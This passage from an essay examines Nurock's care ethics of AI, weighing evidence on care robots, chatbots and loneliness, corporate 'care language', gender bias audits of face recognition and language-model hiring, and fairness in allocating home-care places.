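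The French health authority, HAS, assessed the results in *THERAPIE DIGITALE JOE* (2026). It praised the trial's methods, but the trial had not shown that adding JOE to standard treatment was better than standard treatment alone. A later analysis suggested that JOE reduced attacks among children aged 7 to 11 with more severe asthma. This analysis was unplanned and covered few children, so HAS asked for a new trial in that group.

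The manufacturer's records of everyday use give some evidence about whether children become dependent on JOE. The main reason for stopping was that the child had become independent, the opposite of what Nurock fears. The manufacturer also expects about a quarter of families to decline JOE, some because they do not want to delegate their child's education. These parents seem to share some of Nurock's unease.

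In hospitals, robots mostly distract or comfort children during treatment. *Socially Assistive Robots for Pain Management and Emotional Responses* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed thirteen randomised trials with 619 participants. In the combined results, the robots reduced pain but had no significant effect on anxiety, fear or distress. In one trial with only eighteen girls, pain and anxiety fell when the girls and their parents used the robot together. Perhaps a robot can support the relation between a parent and a frightened child by giving them something to do together.

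Most of these trials were short, and their reported results do not show whether children lose empathy or confuse a robot's program with their parents' concern. Researchers could test for the confusion by giving some children a Meyko with the sad face and others one without it, then asking them some months later who wanted them to take their medicine.

### Chatbots and loneliness

Adults' use of chatbots also bears on whether machines displace human company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting daily with a randomly assigned person helped more than texting with an AI companion, though the human pairs had first met briefly face to face. Machines that act "as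 if" they care can evidently comfort people, which matters to anyone who has nobody else to talk to.

Longer use may be less benign. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. This correlation doesn't establish causation. Someone may see less of her friends because she talks to a chatbot, or she may talk to the chatbot because her friends have moved away. Depression could also cause both.

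The same uncertainty affects part of a large experiment. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to a kind of conversation. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants decided how much longer than five minutes to talk, so this finding is a correlation. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this, because they had no comparison group without a chatbot.

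In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, which also reported more in-person contact. Among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks later, the two-week group was still less lonely. The effect was small, and neither mood nor broader well-being improved significantly. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have influenced their answers. But because the assignment was random, the result is much better evidence of causation than a correlation between heavy use and loneliness would be.

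Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company, and 84.4 per cent said they used it most often for productivity. Without it, some asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A machine can therefore reduce human contact even when nobody mistakes its help for affection. This supports Nurock's fear for relations, but it also complicates her distinction. People often come to care about each other by doing things for each other, so automating those tasks may remove some of the chances for concern to develop. The result is also awkward for Coeckelbergh's hope that machines would free time for personal attention, because these people had more contact with others when they gave up ChatGPT, with no significant change in their working hours.

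### Companies and the language of care

In July 2026, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney questioned how AI companies talk about care in *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They cite an OpenAI policy paper that recommends care work for people who lose their jobs, and Anthropic's constitution, which speaks of genuine care for users. They fear "care-washing", in which caring words disguise conduct that serves the company. They point out that the more caring course is often to discourage people from using a system, while companies want them to keep using it. They do not show that either company's concern is insincere, but they do suggest checking whether a company's products ever send a lonely user to find human help.

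Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues also argue that if people accept that technology can care, they will expect less of care and find the absence of human company easier to accept. Nurock feared a similar confusion in a child with a robot, but their worry is about a whole society. They don't measure such a change, but they report that people who rely on long-term care, who would be among the first to notice it, are particularly concerned about it.

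The third worry is that governments may treat AI as a remedy for caregivers' needs and give them even fewer resources. Societies have long undervalued caregivers, many of whom are women. The critics accept that technology can support professionals and help people live independently, but they want minimum standards, independent oversight and a central role for caregivers in design. They are developing such standards themselves, so they have a stake in what they recommend. Their warning also points to the weakness in Coeckelbergh's hope for more personal care, since a care home that uses a robot to save ten hours of nursing a week can either have nurses spend those hours with residents or stop paying for them.

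## Is bias in the data or in the structure?

Nurock thinks that bias in AI is above all structural, because it comes from ideas about people and authority that shape what developers build. Better data would leave those ideas in place. She calls a second kind of bias conjunctural, meaning that it comes from circumstances that could change. Many people have this kind in mind when they think of bias as a fault that engineers can correct. If software makes more mistakes about women, the usual explanation is that its developers trained and tested it mostly on men, and were mostly men themselves. The usual remedies are to collect better samples, audit the results for each group and hire more varied teams. Nurock agrees that companies must correct bias of this kind.

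### What audits can fix

The best evidence for the usual view comes from tests of software that labels faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first found that in two collections of photographs that researchers used to test facial analysis, 79.6 per cent and 86.2 per cent of the people had lighter skin. They then built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

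The three products labelled between 87.9 and 93.7 per cent of these portraits correctly overall, but their error rates were between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Poorer photographs from some African parliaments could have explained the difference, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were as sharp as the European ones. The products still did worst on darker-skinned women. The companies had not described their training data, so the researchers could only suggest that it contained too few such faces. They recommended more inclusive test collections and separate accuracy figures for each group.

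*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Relations between men and women had hardly changed in that time, so engineers could evidently remove much of this bias without waiting for society to improve. But Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.37 and 22.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. They could have tested their products in the same way, and a purely technical account of bias does not explain why they lagged behind.

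*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested language models for gender bias in hiring. Each model was told to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. The study used pairs of applications that differed only in the name and compared how often men and women got a yes. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve later models favored women, by 0.18 to 5.8 points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap.

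Gao and colleagues suspect that the change came from the later stage of training, when developers adjust the behaviour of a model that has already learned from text. They did not test this explanation, and one model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation of models. Still, the results show that a model trained on the writing of an unequal society need not reproduce that society's preference for men.

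Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, whether they would hire a candidate and what they would pay. Given the same résumé, the models were on average 14.46 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man, but most of them offered her less money. The pay gap averaged under three cents in the dollar across industries. Neither telling the models to be fair nor asking for their reasons reliably removed the differences. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of the bias may also depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered wording in job descriptions.

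Comparing identical résumés would also miss a bias reported in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025). Across occupations, women appear younger than men online, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between them in the workforce. Walsh reports for the University of California that when ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 résumés, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them less experience. It also rated older men as more qualified. The researchers criticise companies for relying too much on simple filters, according to Stanford University (2025).

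Companies can therefore correct one bias and leave another in place. A defender of audits would add pay and age to the list of things to test. That is a good answer as long as someone notices what else the list is missing.

### Why Nurock looks beyond the data

Nurock begins with the photographs of ENIAC, an early computer that an American team started building in 1943. She counts it among the origins of AI. The photographs show eight white men. Women worked on the project too, but one of them, Betty Snyder, recalled that people "forgot" to call them for official pictures. When the army used a publicity photograph in a recruitment advertisement, it cropped out the three women in it. Nurock, drawing on the sociologist Alison Adam, argues that computing came to look like men's work as it gained prestige.

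She therefore doubts that hiring more women will be enough. She sees a trap in campaigns that urge girls into the "hard" sciences, because they can reinforce the idea that the "soft" subjects people associate with women are worth less. The photographs are good evidence about who got the credit for ENIAC, but they do not show that leaving women out of the record changed how any machine worked.

Her next example is a system in some cars that let drivers make phone calls by voice but worked properly only for men. Recordings of more women might have fixed this. Tom Schalk, a vice-president of ATX, one of the companies responsible for such systems, instead suggested training sessions to teach women to speak louder into the microphone. Nurock says this proposal assumes that a voice giving orders must be a man's and that people should adapt to technology. A gap in the data may explain why the system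 failed for women, but it doesn't explain why Schalk suggested that they change.

Digital assistants are Nurock's strongest example, because their bias would not show up in an audit of error rates. Siri, Cortana and Alexa have no sex, but companies gave them female names, and users readily think of an assistant as a woman. When a user called Siri a bitch, it replied, "I'd blush if I could." Nurock objects that such replies encourage abuse and may make it habitual. Better sampling would not have helped, because the fault was in the character designers created. They could quickly rewrite the line, but they might write another like it unless they also changed their idea of what an assistant should be like.

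Buolamwini only partly holds the view that Nurock opposes. She coined the phrase "coded gaze", by analogy with the male gaze, for the views that people with the power to write code spread through their systems. Nurock adopts the phrase. Buolamwini and Gebru also call it reductionist to sort everyone into male and female, as the corrected products still do. They cite an investigation which found that American police were more likely to subject Black people to face recognition searches, an unfairness that equal error rates would not fix.

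### The artificialisation of ethics

Nurock fears that AI will strengthen old habits as well as preserve them. She calls this process the artificialisation of ethics and explains it through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of naturalisation. In *La domination masculine* (1998), Bourdieu described how relations of domination become habits of thought. People forget the history behind an arrangement and come to see it as natural, in the sense of both normal and biological, and as part of what men and women essentially are. For example, a family that leaves the care of grandparents to its daughters for generations might end up believing that girls are simply better at it.

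Artificialisation adds another layer when developers put such a habit into code, often without noticing. People tend to think machines are impartial, so they take the result to be impartial too, and therefore morally good. Suppose a care agency trains software on its old records, and the software learns to offer less help to families with daughters. A family could ask a clerk why she made that decision, but when it comes as a score, they may assume that somebody has worked it out properly.

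The software at first only reflects what people did, but once they treat its output as advice, they change their behaviour to match it. Nurock's example is again the women whom Schalk wanted to speak louder. She has the same worry about cars that engineers program from moral dilemmas, because people would then mistake one contestable view of ethics for a neutral one. She says the problem arises partly because people see AI as impartial.

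An experiment on race and hiring supports the last step. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that people showed little bias when they chose between candidates on their own. When an AI gave them biased recommendations, they followed them, about 90 per cent of the time even when the bias was severe. The experiment does not establish that they thought the AI was impartial, or that they kept its preferences afterwards. It also complicates the image of the mirror, because people choosing on their own were less biased than the recommendations they followed.

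Nurock's idea that code fixes old habits in place, a kind of fossilisation, has less support, and she grants that deep learning might seem to prevent it. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the preference for men had disappeared or reversed in every model released after 2023, much faster than prejudices usually change. But a few companies made that change on behalf of everyone who uses their models, and an employer could not know whether a model favoured men or women without testing it.

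### The artificialist fallacy

Nurock also devotes a chapter of her 2024 book to the artificialist fallacy, the mistake of treating what technology does or makes possible as therefore good or inevitable. The name recalls the naturalistic fallacy, the philosopher G. E. Moore's 1903 term for attempts to define goodness as a natural property, such as being pleasant. Nurock's fallacy resembles a looser sense of Moore's term, concluding that something is good because it is natural. Arguing that hospitals should automate a task because they now can makes the same mistake as arguing that women should do the caring because they always have.

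A separate paper calls it an "artificialistic fallacy" to defend AI's influence on the grounds that AI already exists. It argues that ethics initiatives can make the same mistake if they concentrate on refining, explaining and supervising AI products without asking about the products' basic ethical effect.

Many arguments for a technology do not commit the fallacy. A hospital that expects software to shorten its waiting lists has a reason to use it, though the expectation may turn out to be true or false. Calling a technology inevitable is a prediction, which is different from calling it good. Nurock worries about predictions that help make themselves true. A government might stop training interpreters because it expects machines to replace them, and a few years later have no choice but to use the machines.

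Evidence could refute some of what Nurock says about bias. If auditors found no remaining bias in pay, age or tone after companies retrained their models, she would struggle to maintain that better data and training are not enough. If mixed teams regularly built assistants without the submissive manner, staffing would matter more than she allows.

Her claim that the underlying structure is patriarchal is harder to test. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for men seems to support it. But someone could also explain a later model's preference for women as overcompensation and GPT-5.4-mini's equal treatment as false neutrality. No result would then count against the claim. To make it testable, Nurock would need to say in advance how a system free of patriarchal structure would behave. Her objection to Siri's reply is a moral judgement, so disputing it requires reasons rather than error rates.

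### Responsibility and design

Since Nurock finds bias throughout the making of a technology, her remedies go beyond data. According to Brons's account for Ethics of Care, Nurock warns that complex systems make it hard to hold anyone responsible, because people blame the algorithm, the company or the group until nobody seems answerable. Her alternative is relational responsibility, the shared commitment to preventing harm that she draws from Young. An engineer, a personnel manager and a regulator would all have a responsibility to act on a biased hiring tool, even if none of them was to blame for it.

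Relational responsibility is more convincing as an addition to blame than as a replacement for it. The audits of face software suggest that blame is still useful, since Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved after researchers publicly named them, while the companies they had not named lagged behind. A woman who loses a job because of a biased tool also has a complaint against somebody in particular.

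Nurock proposes ethical reflection throughout a technology's development, which she calls "ethics by design". She contrasts it with "anticipatory design", which assumes a particular future and builds for it. She thinks developers should ask whether a technology encourages relations or mere connexions, and how it treats vulnerability, ordinary life and democracy. They should also consider people whom users seldom see, such as the workers who do small online tasks for AI companies. Nurock joins ethics, politics and poetics in an outlook she calls "polethics", because she thinks people need to imagine other futures as well as judge and govern the technology they have. She takes this combination from the French poet Michel Deguy.

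Her UNESCO chair applies the same idea to research. According to the UNESCO EVA Chair's *Overview of the Chair*, it aims to include ethics throughout the innovation process, and its three lines of research are freedoms and determinisms, gender, and responsibilities. It aims to develop clinical practices as well as theory, and to bring researchers together with civil society, politicians and businesses, especially through North-South exchanges. It also promotes pluralism of gender and culture in new technologies. A team that adopted all these aims would still have to decide what to do when they conflicted.

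### Who gets the last place?

Nurock mentions that algorithms already prescribe who gets what in health care, but she does not work through an example. One would be a local authority that has one place left for help at home and uses software to summarise social workers' notes and rank people for it.

The summaries themselves may be biased. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* reports that Google's Gemma model described men more directly ("he is disabled") and women more mildly ("she requires assistance"). It also put less emphasis on women's physical and mental health, so a manager who relied on it might give women too little help. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. The authority could still deal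 with this particular bias by choosing the better model and testing it regularly.

Other problems would remain. The ranking might move a couple down the list because the wife is coping, treating her unpaid nursing as a reason to send no help. Somebody also decided how many places to offer. Cohn (2020), in *In A Different Code*, argues from care ethics that debates about whether AI is fair often hide the question of what it is for. One use he approves of is telling people about public help they may be entitled to. The authority could use its records for that as well as for rationing.

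It would still have to give the last place to someone. Suppose a social worker has visited Mrs Martin for years and is fond of her, while Mr Petit is a stranger to everyone in the office and his need is slightly greater. A rule that ranks people by need gives him the place, and impartial rules exist partly to protect people like him. Care ethics might favour Mrs Martin because of the relationship, or it might give no answer, since both are vulnerable.

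Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, accept that impartiality has this advantage. They write about moral distance, which makes it easier to treat people badly when we do not see them or have only a small part in a decision. Their example is Amazon, which used software to rate delivery drivers and dismissed them by automatic email. They want people who develop and use such systems to consider relationships, circumstances, vulnerability and the voices of those affected. But they say these four ideas would not work as a checklist, so an auditor could not easily tell whether a developer had followed them.

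They also quote a principle from the business ethicists Burton and Dunn that does set priorities. A firm should first make sure that the least advantaged come to no harm, and may then favour those with whom it has a close relationship. This principle does not help the authority. If going without help would harm both people, the principle gives no way to choose between them. If neither would be harmed, the place goes to Mrs Martin because the office knows her, which is the favouritism a public service should avoid.

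Nurock has a better reply. She says in her 2020 article that care ethics does not necessarily compete with other approaches, and Villegas-Galaviz and Martin also say it complements them. The authority could rank people by need under a public rule and use care ethics to improve what goes into the ranking. Social workers would record what relatives do and what would happen if they stopped. Before the decision became final, Mrs Martin could tell a person that the neighbour who cooks for her is moving away. If this made her need greater than Mr Petit's, she would get the place, for a reason that would have counted equally for him.

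This arrangement leaves the choice between the two of them to an impartial rule, and care ethicists have to accept that. It also favours people who can explain their situation. Mr Petit may not know that he can ask for a review, so somebody should visit him before the authority decides.
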